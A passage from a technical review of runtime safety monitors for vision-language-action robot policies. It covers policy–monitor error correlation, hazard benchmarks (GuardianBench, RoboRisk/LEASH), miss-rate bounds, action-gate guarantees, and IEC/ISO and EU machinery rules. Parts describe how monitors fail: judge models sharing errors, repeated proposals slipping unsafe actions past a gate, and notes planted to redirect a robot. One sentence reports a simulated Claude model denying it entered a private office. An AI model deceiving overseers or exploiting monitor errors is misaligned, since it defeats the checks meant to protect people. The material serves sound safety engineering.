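The features also contain information that an outside observer lacks. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on PaliGemma, the VLM on which π0.5 is built, and it reached an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.93 for the probe on π0.5. Training on robot actions had therefore probably added useful information about progress. In simulation, the sparse features detected 99% of π0.5's failures with 3% false alarms, but the written explanations named the right type of failure in only about a third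 of cases.

### Failures that the features don't show

When a policy smoothly does something other than what it was instructed to do, its features can still be familiar and its plans consistent. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss such failures and suggest adding a VLM.

The progress probe had a similar problem when a real robot arm poured coffee beans. Its AUC for single moments was 0.26, worse than guessing, while Robometer scored 0.66. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that a small spill barely changes the policy's features. The 0.26 may be partly bad luck, because the test had only 20 runs per task and the probe scored 0.84 on pouring after training on other tasks. In block stacking, the probe scored 0.87 and Robometer 0.53, which suggests the two methods catch different failures.

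The progress probe would probably not raise an alarm over the bleach, because the delivery is on schedule. VLA-FAIL's distance score would rise only if the policy's network represented the puddle as unfamiliar.

Tabbara and colleagues shared an encoder for a different purpose, a language-conditioned safety filter that evaluates actions using the average of the vectors from π0.5's vision-language backbone. In a task where the arm had to stack four blocks in a set order, a filter given exact positions kept the arm to the right order in 94% of runs, compared with 64% for the filter using π0.5's vectors. They suggest that averaging discards information about where things are. In some runs, the arm also moved out of the camera's view.

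If π0.5 also drove the arm, the policy and the filter could both fail on an object that its backbone represented poorly. The experiments don't test this because simpler controllers drove the arm. A monitor with its own backbone might still detect the object, depending on how much its errors differ from the policy's.

### How often separate systems err together

In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each was correct on more than 99% of a million random inputs, but on some inputs eight failed at once. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), two or more programs failed on 1,255 inputs, compared with the 127 expected if failures had been independent.

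Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They tested 48 programs written in three programming languages with models from several companies. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Diversity still helped, as a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have been below one, so shared errors accounted for nearly all of the remaining failures.

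Shape of Code notes that the common specification may cause many of the shared mistakes. A robot's policy and monitor can have the same problem if they share a definition of success. If that definition requires only that a box be delivered, a delivery that spreads bleach down the aisle counts as a success for both.

Language models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on this leaderboard and 7 on another. More accurate models made more similar errors, even across companies. When one model judged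 another's answers, it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

No published study appears to have measured how much more often than chance a robot policy and its monitor fail on the same cases. The results above come from program code and text questions, and the 60% counts only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't provide a value for ρ, though they are a good reason not to assume it is zero.

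### Using different models, sensors and checks

The easiest remedy is to use a different backbone for the monitor, but products with different names can share a backbone. OpenVLA's image encoder, for example, includes DINOv2, which Ronecker and colleagues used for their anomaly detector. If a robot used both, its policy and monitor would share DINOv2 despite coming from different developers. Kim and Garg's results also suggest that changing vendors removes only part of the overlap.

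A different sensor helps with problems that changing the model can't fix. A second camera mounted elsewhere is unlikely to have the same smear or glare, and a thermal camera could show a fire on a landing pad that smoke hides from an ordinary camera. But if both cameras feed the same encoder, its weaknesses still affect how both images are interpreted.

A plain geometric check, like the laser scanner's check for pallets, uses no learned features. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a company's paper about its own system, argues that a model's confidence in itself has the same blind spots as the model. It calls for checks that differ from the model in function as well as in implementation, with the final decision based on validated physics. Such checks work well for stopping distances but not for the bleach, which the scanner doesn't detect.

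### Measuring joint failure

Engineers can compare candidate monitors cheaply before they put one on a robot. They give the policy's backbone and each candidate the same labeled scenes, then calculate a measure called error consistency, which Goel and colleagues use as the starting point for their own:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

c_obs is the share of scenes on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. If each model is 90% accurate, c_exp is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A c_obs of 0.91 then gives a k of 0.5, and both models are wrong on 5.5% of scenes instead of the 1% expected by chance.

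This measures errors in judging scenes, but a policy can also fail because of its actions. A direct test is to run the actual policy, record all its errors and count how many the monitor misses, then do the same with a different policy's errors in the same scenes. If the monitor misses far more of the first policy's errors, and the two sets of errors are otherwise similar, the monitor and the first policy probably share a weakness.

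The test needs many runs because errors are rare. With an error rate of 1%, 1,000 runs produce only about ten errors. A monitor that misses 40% of errors would miss two or fewer of those ten about one time in six, and could then be mistaken for one that misses 10%. With 10,000 runs and about 100 errors, the two would be easy to tell apart.

Researchers can produce errors faster by deliberately damaging a part that the monitor and policy share. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of OpenVLA's simulated camera image with a black rectangle, which reduced successes from 57 to 17 in 100 runs. A probe on OpenVLA's features still distinguished the moments just before a failure from earlier ones, with an AUC of 0.97. But the probe had trained on the same tasks and starting positions with the same kind of damage. When the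 researchers shifted the image instead of covering part of it, the AUC fell to 0.69.

With undamaged images, the probe raised an average of 3.3 warnings per run. A higher threshold would reduce these but could also miss more failures, so a joint-failure test has to set the threshold before counting the failures that raise no warning.

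## Testing a monitor without real accidents

Measuring a monitor's miss rate takes hundreds of hazards, and a robot rarely meets one in ordinary work. If one warehouse trip in 1,000 has a hazard and the robot makes 30 trips an hour, it needs about 10,000 hours to meet 300 hazards, and every miss could cause an accident. Engineers therefore create hazards on purpose or reuse recorded failures. Each method makes some hazards easier or harder to detect than they would be in real use.

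### Where test hazards come from

| Method | What it can make too easy | What it can make too hard |
|---|---|---|
| Placing odd objects in a simulator | The scene is tidy, so the object stands out | Artificial images confuse some detectors that work well on real ones |
| Editing hazards into real images | Sharp edges or missing shadows give the hazard away | A badly drawn fire may not look like a fire |
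| Altering successful runs so that they fail | The same alteration recurs, and a detector can learn to recognize it | Some altered runs end in a scene that barely differs from success |
| Staging harmless props | Someone has put the prop in plain view of the camera | A prop can lack useful cues, such as the smoke from a real fire |
| Replaying recorded failures | The collection contains only failures that somebody noticed | The cameras may have been in the wrong place for the monitor |

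Replay also can't show whether braking would have helped, because the robot in the recording carries on regardless of any alarm the monitor raises. A simulator that can return to a saved moment avoids this problem, and *RESCUE* used one to compare responses to the same failure.

A test also needs a definition of a hazard. *SafeLoop* (2026) reserves the word for events that risk damage or loss of control, such as a collision, a flailing arm or a toppled object, and treats a missed grasp as only a task failure. Many robot datasets consist mostly of task failures, so good performance on them is little evidence of how a monitor handles hazards.

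### Altered runs and natural failures

Guardian is one of the fine-tuned detectors that Navasardyan and colleagues tested. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Guardian* (2026), its developers generated 36,000 training examples by perturbing successful runs, some from the simulator RLBench and some from BridgeDataV2, a collection of recordings of real robot arms. This method produces many failures without breaking anything. VLMs wrote a step-by-step explanation for each example.

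*FailBench* shows how well such training carries over. It contains 2,197 finished attempts from 14 public sources, 54% of them failures. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally. In the rest, a person made the mistake deliberately or software altered a successful run. Navasardyan and colleagues kept the original sources' labels, inspected about a quarter of the attempts by hand, and replaced those whose labels were wrong or ambiguous.

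Guardian scored highest, 85%, on its developers' altered BridgeDataV2 runs, the same kind of data it had trained on. It scored 74% on natural failures its developers recorded with a different arm, and 50%, no better than chance, on another group's recordings of a real policy. Navasardyan and colleagues warn that constructed failures can leave traces that a detector learns to recognize. Guardian's scores are consistent with this, although the robots, cameras and tasks also differed between datasets.

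Natural failures aren't always harder to judge than deliberate ones. Gemini 3 Flash scored 90% on one set of deliberate mistakes, 67% on another and 89% on one set of natural failures. Accuracy depended more on what evidence was needed to judge the outcome. Models did well when an object's movement revealed the outcome, but none exceeded 60% on an assembly dataset in which success often depended on precise contact between small parts.

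The 13 models ranked in nearly the same order on simulated recordings as on real ones, with a rank correlation of 0.95. But the differences between models were smaller in simulation, so simulated tests may understate how much worse a cheap monitor would be on a real robot.

### One scene with two instructions

A model can do well on a hazard test by learning which scenes look dangerous. To prevent this, *GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the scene the same and changes the instruction. One image shows a candle, a lighter and a coffee table, with curtains by the window. Lighting the candle on the coffee table is safe, but lighting it and putting it on the windowsill could start a fire.

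The benchmark has 1,512 such pairs. Its 14 hazard categories come from international standards for machinery, fire, food hygiene and chemicals. A language model generated the scenes and instructions, and an image generator produced pictures of the scenes. Experts rated the severity and likelihood of harm from each hazardous instruction on scales of 1 to 5, and Lu and colleagues kept the instruction only if the product of the two ratings was at least 9.

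A model gets a pair right only if it approves the safe instruction and rejects the unsafe one. A model that judges only the image gives both the same verdict and scores zero. Lu and colleagues tested 16 VLMs but left three Google models out of the averages because related models had helped generate the data. On average, the other 13, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, approved 88% of the safe instructions but rejected only 30% of the unsafe ones. They got 24% of the pairs right and gave both instructions the same verdict in 70%.

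In 78% of the missed hazards, the model's written reasoning didn't mention the crucial detail, such as the curtains. These models date from 2025 and early 2026 at the latest, so newer ones may do better.

Generated images may have made the test harder. The researchers also wrote 50 pairs for real photographs, and all 16 models together got 49% of those right, compared with about 27% of the pairs with generated images. But the photographs came with different instructions, so the images may not explain the whole difference.

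Fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 28% to 91% on pairs it had not trained on, but the training and test pairs came from the same process, as in Guardian's best result.

Changing the instruction is a realistic test for a robot that takes many orders. The warehouse robot always has the same job, but conditions on the floor change. Lu and colleagues point to an older benchmark, MSSBench, that keeps the request fixed and changes the image, which is closer to what the warehouse robot's monitor has to handle.

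### Hazards that appear during a task

A still image can't show a hazard developing during a task, such as a hand reaching into a basket just as a robot brings a knife. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces RoboRisk, a benchmark that includes such events. It has 92 simulated tasks and 13 for a real arm, and a general-purpose model controls the arm in all of them. In 15 of the simulated tasks and two of the real ones, the hazard appears after the robot has started. For example, a cat jumps into the laundry basket while the arm is lifting a dumbbell, or a person reaches for a cup as the robot pours hot water.

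Other tasks involve harmful instructions, a laptop in the path of a drink, written notes meant to redirect the robot, and facts it must remember, such as an allergy. Human reviewers decided whether each run was harmful. They counted near misses as harm, such as carrying a knife over a hand without dropping it.

LEASH, the safeguard that Zhu and colleagues tested, adds three checks, or gates:

- The task gate reviews the instruction before planning starts.
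- The action gate reviews each proposed action before the arm moves.
- The commit gate interrupts a long action before the gripper opens or the robot pours.

At each gate, the fast model Jev receives the camera images and a written safety policy and returns a safety score from 0 to 1. The software blocks the step if the score is at or below a threshold of 0.5 at the first two gates or 0.3 at the third. After a blocked action, the planner must propose another or stop.

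Each planner ran three times on each of the 15 simulated tasks with sudden hazards, for 45 runs. The table gives the number of those runs that were harmful, then the share of harmful runs across all 92 simulated tasks.

| Planner | Sudden hazards, without LEASH | Sudden hazards, with LEASH | All tasks, without LEASH | All tasks, with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 0 | 11.2% | 0% |
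| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 0 | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35 | 8 | 61.2% | 12.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 8 | 9 | 9.1% | 5.8% |

LEASH reduced overall harm for every planner, but for Gemini 4 Argon it made no real difference to harm from sudden hazards. The timing of the gates may be part of the reason. If a hand enters the basket while the knife is moving, no gate checks the scene again until the gripper is about to open, and by then the knife may have passed over the hand. Zhu and colleagues also report that Argon sometimes ignored the safety policy.

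The table doesn't isolate the effect of the gates, because only the planners with LEASH received the policy's 13 safety rules. Zhu and colleagues didn't test the rules alone. In simulation, the task gate blocked only about half of the unsafe goals, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused all the harmful instructions that got past it, so the rules may account for much of the difference between planners with and without LEASH. Each gate call took 1.5 to 2 s. An arm can wait that long, but the warehouse robot would travel 2.3 to 3 m in that time.

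In tests on the real robot arm, the researchers used silicone knives, unpowered phone shells, an electric candle and a mannequin. Four of the five planners caused no harm with LEASH in 13 runs each. But none of the four completed the two tasks that required moving a blade near the mannequin's hand, so they were safe partly because they didn't do those tasks. GPT-6 Astra had completed similar tasks safely in 30 of 36 simulated runs without LEASH. When the researchers replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip, the models that had declined started the tasks immediately. So a simulator can make a model look less cautious than it will be on a real robot, and it can also make a model look safer.

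### From written scenarios to a robot

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, December 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as text and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had.

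Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so these rates don't represent everyday use. The models were also controlling the robot rather than monitoring it. For testing monitors, the main limitation is probably that a written scenario gives the model information it would otherwise have to perceive. "A toddler asks for the knife on the counter" already identifies the toddler and the knife, while a robot has to recognize both from its cameras.

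In tests, Elhafsi and colleagues' monitor and the Mistral detector showed the same weakness. Both were much more accurate with correct object descriptions than with a real object detector's output. A monitor needs to score well on written scenes, but that score mostly measures judgment rather than perception.

Still images also test perception, but people tend to choose ones in which the hazard is easy to see. On a moving robot, the frames that matter most come earlier, when a puddle is a faint line near the top of the image. Still images also can't reveal slow answers or problems that appear only in video, such as the failure of the 4-bit model that Runwal and colleagues tested.

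Engineers can find where a monitor fails by testing it on the same hazards in several forms. Suppose it catches 95% of puddles described in words, 90% shown in photographs and 60% seen from the moving robot. It then judges hazards and recognizes them in clear images fairly well, and the main problem is probably distance, motion or delay.

### Accuracy, timing and rarity

AUC is the area under a curve that plots the share of hazards caught against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. It gives equal weight to all false-alarm rates, including those too high for any robot to be usable.

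Suppose monitor A scores half of all hazards above every harmless scene and ranks the other half at random. Monitor B catches no hazards until its false-alarm rate reaches 25%, and then catches all of them. Both have an AUC of 0.75. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, A catches about half of the hazards and B catches none.

AUC can also hide detection delay. LIBERO-Anomaly-10, the benchmark on which Zhou and colleagues compared RC-NF with VLMs, introduces each fault at a chosen moment in a simulated task. For example, it sets the gripper's friction to zero to make an object slip. Every moment before the fault counts as normal and every later one as abnormal. Knowing exactly when the fault starts is a great advantage of simulation, but AUC gives every abnormal moment equal weight. If a fault lasts 10 s and a detector ranks the first 2 s at random and the rest perfectly, its AUC is 0.9, even though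 the warehouse robot would have traveled 3 m in those 2 s.

Detection time is the delay from the start of the fault to the alarm. It needs to be reported with the miss rate, because the average normally includes only the faults that the monitor caught. For example, a monitor that catches nine faults after 1 s and a tenth after 11 s averages 2 s, but if it missed the tenth, its average would improve to 1 s.

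AUCPDT combines precision (the share of alarms that are real), recall (the share of hazards caught) and detection time in one number. This is convenient for ranking monitors, but in any combined score a strength in one part can offset a weakness in another. A robot with a fixed stopping distance needs a measure that counts late alarms as misses. If the warehouse robot can recognize a puddle from 5 m away, the alarm has to come within 2.6 s, minus the camera and brake delays. A monitor that flags 95 of 100 staged puddles, but only 60 of them in time, therefore has a miss rate of 40%.

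A balanced test, in which half the trips contain hazards, greatly overstates a monitor's precision (the share of its alarms that are real) if hazards are rare in actual use. A monitor that catches 77% of hazards and raises false alarms on 23% of harmless trips has a precision of 77% in such a test. When only one trip in 1,000 has a hazard, about one in 300 of its alarms is real. The monitor's miss rate and false-alarm rate can carry over to real use if the test cases are realistic, but its precision can't because it depends on how common hazards are.

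Average precision has the same problem, because a random score gets an average precision roughly equal to the share of abnormal moments. On the LIBERO-Anomaly-10 fault in which the gripper stays open, RC-NF without the robot's state had an AUC of only 0.63 but an average precision of 0.86, so most of the moments in that test were probably abnormal.

Training on extra hazards has a similar side effect. *SafeLoop* samples the moments before hazards more densely because they are rare. A risk score trained this way will tend to be too high in ordinary operation unless engineers recalibrate it.

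### Three hundred hazards and no misses

Suppose a monitor catches every one of n staged hazards. Its true miss rate q may still be above zero, because a monitor that misses a few hazards can get through a short test by luck. If the hazards are independent, the chance of no misses is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

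The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. For 300 staged hazards, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. A monitor with a true miss rate of 1% would catch all 300 about one time in 20, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049.

| Result | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| No misses in 13 hazards | 21% |
| No misses in 300 hazards | 1.0% |
| One miss in 300 hazards | 1.6% |
| No misses in 3,000 hazards | 0.1% |

The same calculation applies to the real arm in RoboRisk, where 13 runs without harm are compatible with a harm rate of up to 21%, even if the runs are independent and typical of real use. Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, about the break-even level in *RESCUE*, likewise takes around 300 harmless runs without a false alarm.

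Test trials can easily fail to be independent. If engineers film 10 puddles from 30 angles each, they have 300 recordings, but a puddle that the monitor can't recognize from one angle may be just as hard to recognize from the others. If all the recordings of a puddle succeed or fail together, n is effectively 10 and the bound is 26%. In RoboRisk, GPT-6 Astra with LEASH caused no harm in 276 simulated runs, which gives a bound of 1.1%. But these runs were three repetitions of 92 tasks, which were variations on 19 basic tasks. Counting only the 19 basic tasks gives a bound of 15%.

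Repeated testing on the same cases also weakens the bound. If the monitor misses four of 300 puddles and the engineers reword the prompt until it catches them all, they have fitted the prompt to those puddles. To claim a miss rate of at most 1%, they need to test the monitor on 300 new puddles and have it catch every one.

Even a perfect test covers only hazards like those in it. Suppose engineers stage 300 varied puddles, and 80% of the real hazards in the warehouse resemble them. The rest are things that nobody thought to stage, such as a hanging cable or a smoking battery. If the monitor misses 1% of the first group and half of the second, its overall miss rate is

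0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.8%

Staging 3,000 more puddles could lower only the first term, which is already below 1%. Engineers can learn about the second term by leaving out whole kinds of hazard when they choose the prompt and threshold, then testing the monitor on those kinds. They can also compare each real incident with the staged collection. If one incident in five resembles nothing in the collection, the 80% figure is about right.

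## What can be certified

A monitor that catches 300 staged hazards in a row probably has a low miss rate for hazards of that kind. But the robot can still roll into a puddle that the monitor has flagged if the alarm comes too late or the fallback is the wrong one. A certificate would have to cover everything from when a hazard comes into view until the robot is safe.

### Five links in the safety claim

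If the policy doesn't deal with a hazard by itself, five things have to go right. The hazard must be visible to the sensors from far enough away, the monitor must flag it, the answer must come in time, the chosen fallback must suit the scene, and the backup controller must work. Let q₁ be the chance that the hazard isn't visible, and let q₂ to q₅ be the chances that each later link fails when all the earlier ones have held. Then

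chance of harm per hazard ≤ q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ + q₅

The sum holds even if a single cause tends to break several links, so the failures don't have to be independent. The last column gives values for the warehouse robot. The 1% limit follows from 300 staged hazards without a miss, and the 0.6% limit follows from 500 queries without a late answer. The other values are invented.

| Link | Support available today | Example |
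|---|---|---|
| The hazard is visible | Neither proof nor general statistics, since nobody can list every form a hazard may take | 2% |
| The monitor flags it | Statistics for the kinds of hazard that engineers have staged, nothing for other kinds | 1% |
| The answer comes in time | Proof if a timer on the robot starts a fallback by itself, otherwise statistics | 0.6% |
| The fallback suits the scene | Statistics from small tests, such as the 40 harbor scenes | 5% |
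| The backup controller works | Proof for simple backups with known physics, statistics for learned ones | 0.01% |

The total risk of harmful failure is 8.6% per hazard. If one trip in 1,000 has a hazard and the robot makes 30 trips an hour, that allows about one harmful failure every 390 hours. A perfect backup controller would lower the total by only 0.01 percentage points, yet most of the mathematical work has gone into that controller. AESOP's theorem covers the backup controller but assumes the model's answer arrives in time, and the coverage theorem for world models bounds prediction errors, not harm.

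The total is also less certain than the five values in it. If each value is a 95% upper bound, the chance that all five are correct may be as low as 75%. Engineers can get 95% confidence in the total by using a 99% bound for each link. For a test of n staged hazards with no misses, this raises the upper bound on the miss rate from about 3/n to about 4.6/n, so showing a miss rate below 1% takes about 460 hazards instead of 300.

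### How a 5% error becomes 40%

A monitor's error rate can also be the wrong number to use in the calculation. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a gate that checks each action a policy proposes and passes control to a verified fallback if it rejects the action. An action counts as unsafe if it breaks a safety limit or leaves the robot without a working fallback.

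Suppose the gate wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe actions. A policy proposes ten unsafe actions one after another, and the robot carries out the first one that passes. If the gate's errors are independent, the chance that an unsafe action gets through is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

With 50 tries, the chance is 92%. Repeated tries alone produce this result, even if the policy isn't designed to fool the gate. The chance also depends on how the gate's errors are correlated. For ten actions, it stays at 5% if the gate is wrong about all of them or none, for instance because of a smear on the lens, and rises to 50% if the gate is never wrong about two of them at once.

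In the LEASH tests on robot arms, a planner whose action was blocked had to propose another or stop. If a gate had an independent 5% chance of passing each unsafe action, a planner that proposed three unsafe actions would get at least one through 14% of the time.

### A guarantee for any policy

The gate can fix this by computing the whole set of permitted actions before evaluating any proposal. The chance that this set contains even one unsafe action must then be small. Wan and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a limit on unsafe actions that holds for every possible policy, even one that exploits the gate's errors by choosing the worst permitted action.

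The braking rule for the pallet meets the condition. The scanner's distance reading and its 3 cm error limit determine the maximum permitted speed, and a policy can't change that speed by querying the rule repeatedly.

Extending the guarantee to a whole run takes three more things:

- The policy has no other route to the motors.
- Engineers have verified the fallback and the safety rules in advance, which leaves a small remaining risk η.
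- Nothing the policy reports can loosen the gate. Its suggestions may narrow the permitted set, but a rule that waives the check when the policy is very confident would let a bad policy through.

If αₜ is the gate's risk at step t, then over T steps

chance of breaking a safety limit ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

The limit stays the same if someone replaces the policy halfway through the run, so a company could update its VLA without repeating the safety argument. It would have to repeat the argument if the monitor read the policy's own features, because retraining changes those features and the old test results no longer apply.

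The sum of the per-step risks grows quickly. A robot making ten decisions a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour, so a risk of one in a million per step adds up to 3.6%. To keep the hourly total below 1%, the risk per step must be below about one in 3.6 million. At 5% per step, the sum is 1,800, which is useless as an upper bound because a probability can't exceed 1.

Wan and colleagues show how to avoid most of this. The software estimates a range of states the robot could be in, and a fixed calculation permits only actions that are safe for every state in that range. If the range has a 99.9% probability of containing the true state throughout the hour, the limit is 0.1% + η regardless of the number of steps. The 99.9% has to apply to all the measurements together. For example, thirteen separate 95% ranges are all correct only 51% of the time if their errors are independent.

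The Simplex architecture is the special case with one proposal per step and an exactly known state. A VLM monitor is a much worse fit because the state would have to include facts such as whether the liquid ahead is bleach, and nobody has a method proven to include the true state among its possibilities 99.9% of the time. Miss rates from tests can't replace that proof, because they are averages over the test scenes, while the theorem requires a limit that holds wherever a policy might take the robot. Wan and colleagues make a similar point about conformal thresholds calibrated on the runs of a single policy.

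### Water or bleach

Even an ideal monitor is limited by what its sensors pick up. Imagine two bottles of the same shape with their labels turned away, each lying in a clear puddle. One held water, which the robot can safely drive through, and the other held bleach. Three numbers describe the monitor's position:

- α is the chance that it lets the robot drive through the bleach.
- β is the chance that it refuses to let the robot drive through the water.
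- δ measures how different the two cases look in all the data the monitor receives, from 0 for identical to 1 for always distinguishable. Its formal name is total variation distance.

The second theorem of Wan and colleagues states that

α + β + δ ≥ 1

The monitor lets the robot through the water with probability 1 − β. The monitor's decision depends only on its data, so changing the water to bleach can lower that probability by at most δ. It therefore lets the robot through the bleach with probability at least 1 − β − δ.

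If the camera images of water and bleach puddles are identical, δ is 0 and the monitor stops for both at the same rate. A monitor that stops for 99% of the bleach puddles therefore also stops for 99% of the water puddles. A larger VLM can't change this, because nothing in the images distinguishes the two liquids. For a monitor to stop for at most 10% of the water puddles and let the robot through at most 1% of the bleach puddles, δ must be at least 0.89.

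Looking again helps only if another view reveals a difference between the two cases, such as part of a label. If no available view does, δ stays at 0 however many times the robot looks. For a simple class of sensors with random noise, Wan and colleagues show that their upper limit on δ grows with the square root of the number of looks, so four times as many looks at most double it.

They describe three ways to operate safely without resolving the question. The warehouse can keep bleach out of the aisles, so that the dangerous case doesn't arise. The robot can choose an action that is safe in both cases, such as driving around any liquid. If there is no room for that, it can switch to its fallback and stop before the puddle. Their analysis leaves out a fourth option, which is that a warehouse could accept a limited risk.

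### What safety standards require

Machine builders certify specific safety functions rather than general safety. IEC 61508, the basic international standard for electronic safety systems, defines a safety function as one intended to achieve or maintain a safe state with respect to a specific hazardous event. Stopping before driving into liquid on the floor could be a safety function, but noticing anything dangerous, which is the main attraction of a VLM, is too open-ended to specify or test as one.

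ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) explains how the standards separate random hardware failures from systematic failures, which come from the design. A VLM that overlooks a puddle has a systematic failure, because no part has broken and the same image may well produce the same miss again. Engineers normally prevent such failures by writing a detailed specification and checking the software against it. A learned model gets its behavior from data, and the document lists the lack of a prior specification and limited test coverage among the main obstacles to verifying such a model.

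ISO 13849 applies similar principles to machine controls and grades them from performance level a to e. Level d corresponds to an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Conventional equipment can reach this level. For example, *The Sensor and LiDAR Systems That Make AGVs Safe*, by the truck maker BALYO, describes a safety controller with that rating. The hourly figure mainly concerns hardware, so a VLM could run on a level d computer and still fail to detect one in three puddles.

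ISO 10218, which appeared in a new edition in 2025, covers industrial robots and their work cells. It is more relevant to a soldering arm than to a robot that drives through a warehouse. ASTM F3269 is a practice for aircraft with functions too complex to verify in the usual way. It uses the Simplex architecture, and a drone maker could use a VLA as the complex function. A VLM used as the monitor would need the kind of evidence that this architecture is meant to make unnecessary for complex software.

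According to the ISO/IEC document, mature functional safety standards don't cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it. The document suggests a way to derive acceptance criteria for AI that can't meet the existing standards directly, but it is a technical report and sets no requirements. A planned specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, would set requirements. Its first part covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN. The part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on April 11, 2026.

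### European machinery law

In the European Union, a warehouse robot counts as machinery. Road vehicles, aircraft and seagoing ships mostly come under other rules, such as the IMO code for autonomous ships. A new regulation will replace the 2006 machinery directive on January 20, 2027, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) includes software in its definition of a safety component. An outside body must assess conformity for six categories of product. Two of these concern machine learning, according to a European Parliament summary: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machines with built-in systems that behave this way.

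The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing company, describes a broad reading that includes models whose training ended before the sale. On that reading, a frozen VLM that carries a safety function needs an outside assessment, while a narrow reading requires one only for a system that keeps learning. Sinha and colleagues propose letting the fast detector learn from the slow reasoner. Such a detector would need the assessment under either reading if it served a safety function.

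In *Joint industry position cybersecurity AI related provisions*, industry associations asked to postpone the outside assessment of AI systems until at least 24 months after official guidance on it is final. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed any delay.

In July 2026, the European Union amended the law without that postponement. Under the amendment, most of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission has to add matching AI requirements to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by August 2, 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the effect depends on how the Commission writes them. A manufacturer that wants to sell a robot with an AI safety component in early 2027 may therefore need an outside assessment well before the detailed AI requirements apply.

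### Keeping AI out of the safety function

EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* takes the strictest position: AI may choose a robot's route, but a separate system with defined, verifiable logic must decide whether the robot stops for a worker. Workers share the aisles with vehicles that can weigh 3,000 pounds, and the article argues that an AI-based safety system has no true fail-safe because nobody fully understands how it will behave in every situation.

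This position holds up well against the five links for people and pallets in the robot's path, because the scanner and the braking rule cover both. The scanner doesn't detect the bleach, so q₁ is 1 and the remaining links don't matter.

The article describes an accident of this kind. In 2018, a robot at a fulfillment center in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site and 24 went to the hospital. The robot had worked as designed, but its safety system did not account for what it was carrying. The article recommends assessing the risks of each site before installation, which the American standard R15.08 Part 2 now requires. This is the first of Wan and colleagues' solutions, removing the dangerous case in advance. It works for aerosol cans once somebody has thought of them, but not for hazards that nobody has listed.

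Conventional logic doesn't guarantee a suitable fallback either. A wheeled robot that loses power stops, but a two-legged robot weighing up to 150 pounds falls over, possibly onto someone. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, found that key safety standards lag behind the technology.

### AI on top of a certified layer

A more permissive view is that a VLM can run alongside the certified scanner and brakes if it can only add stops, which leaves the proof for pallets and people intact. The robot otherwise has no protection against the bleach, so a monitor that flags only 60 of 100 puddles in time could still prevent up to 60 accidents. That would be an improvement even without a proven miss rate.

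NVIDIA promotes a version in which AI agents watch the whole site from outside the robots and notice things that onboard sensors might miss. A camera above the aisle could show a puddle that appears only as a faint line in a robot's front camera, which would strengthen the visibility link. NVIDIA sells such systems, and it gives no measurements to support its claim of more proactive protection and fewer slowdowns.

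This view has the best support of the three, but only as long as nobody relies on the extra layer. If warehouse staff start storing open bleach in the aisles because they expect the monitor to detect spills, the VLM is performing a safety function, regardless of how the documents classify it.

The monitor may legally fulfill a safety function even if its manufacturer calls it an extra. Under the definition the European Union adopted for the AI Act in July 2026, a component fulfills a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. A VLM that a manufacturer installs to keep robots out of bleach seems to meet that definition, whether or not the robots also have a certified scanner.

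### Qualifying a monitor for one warehouse

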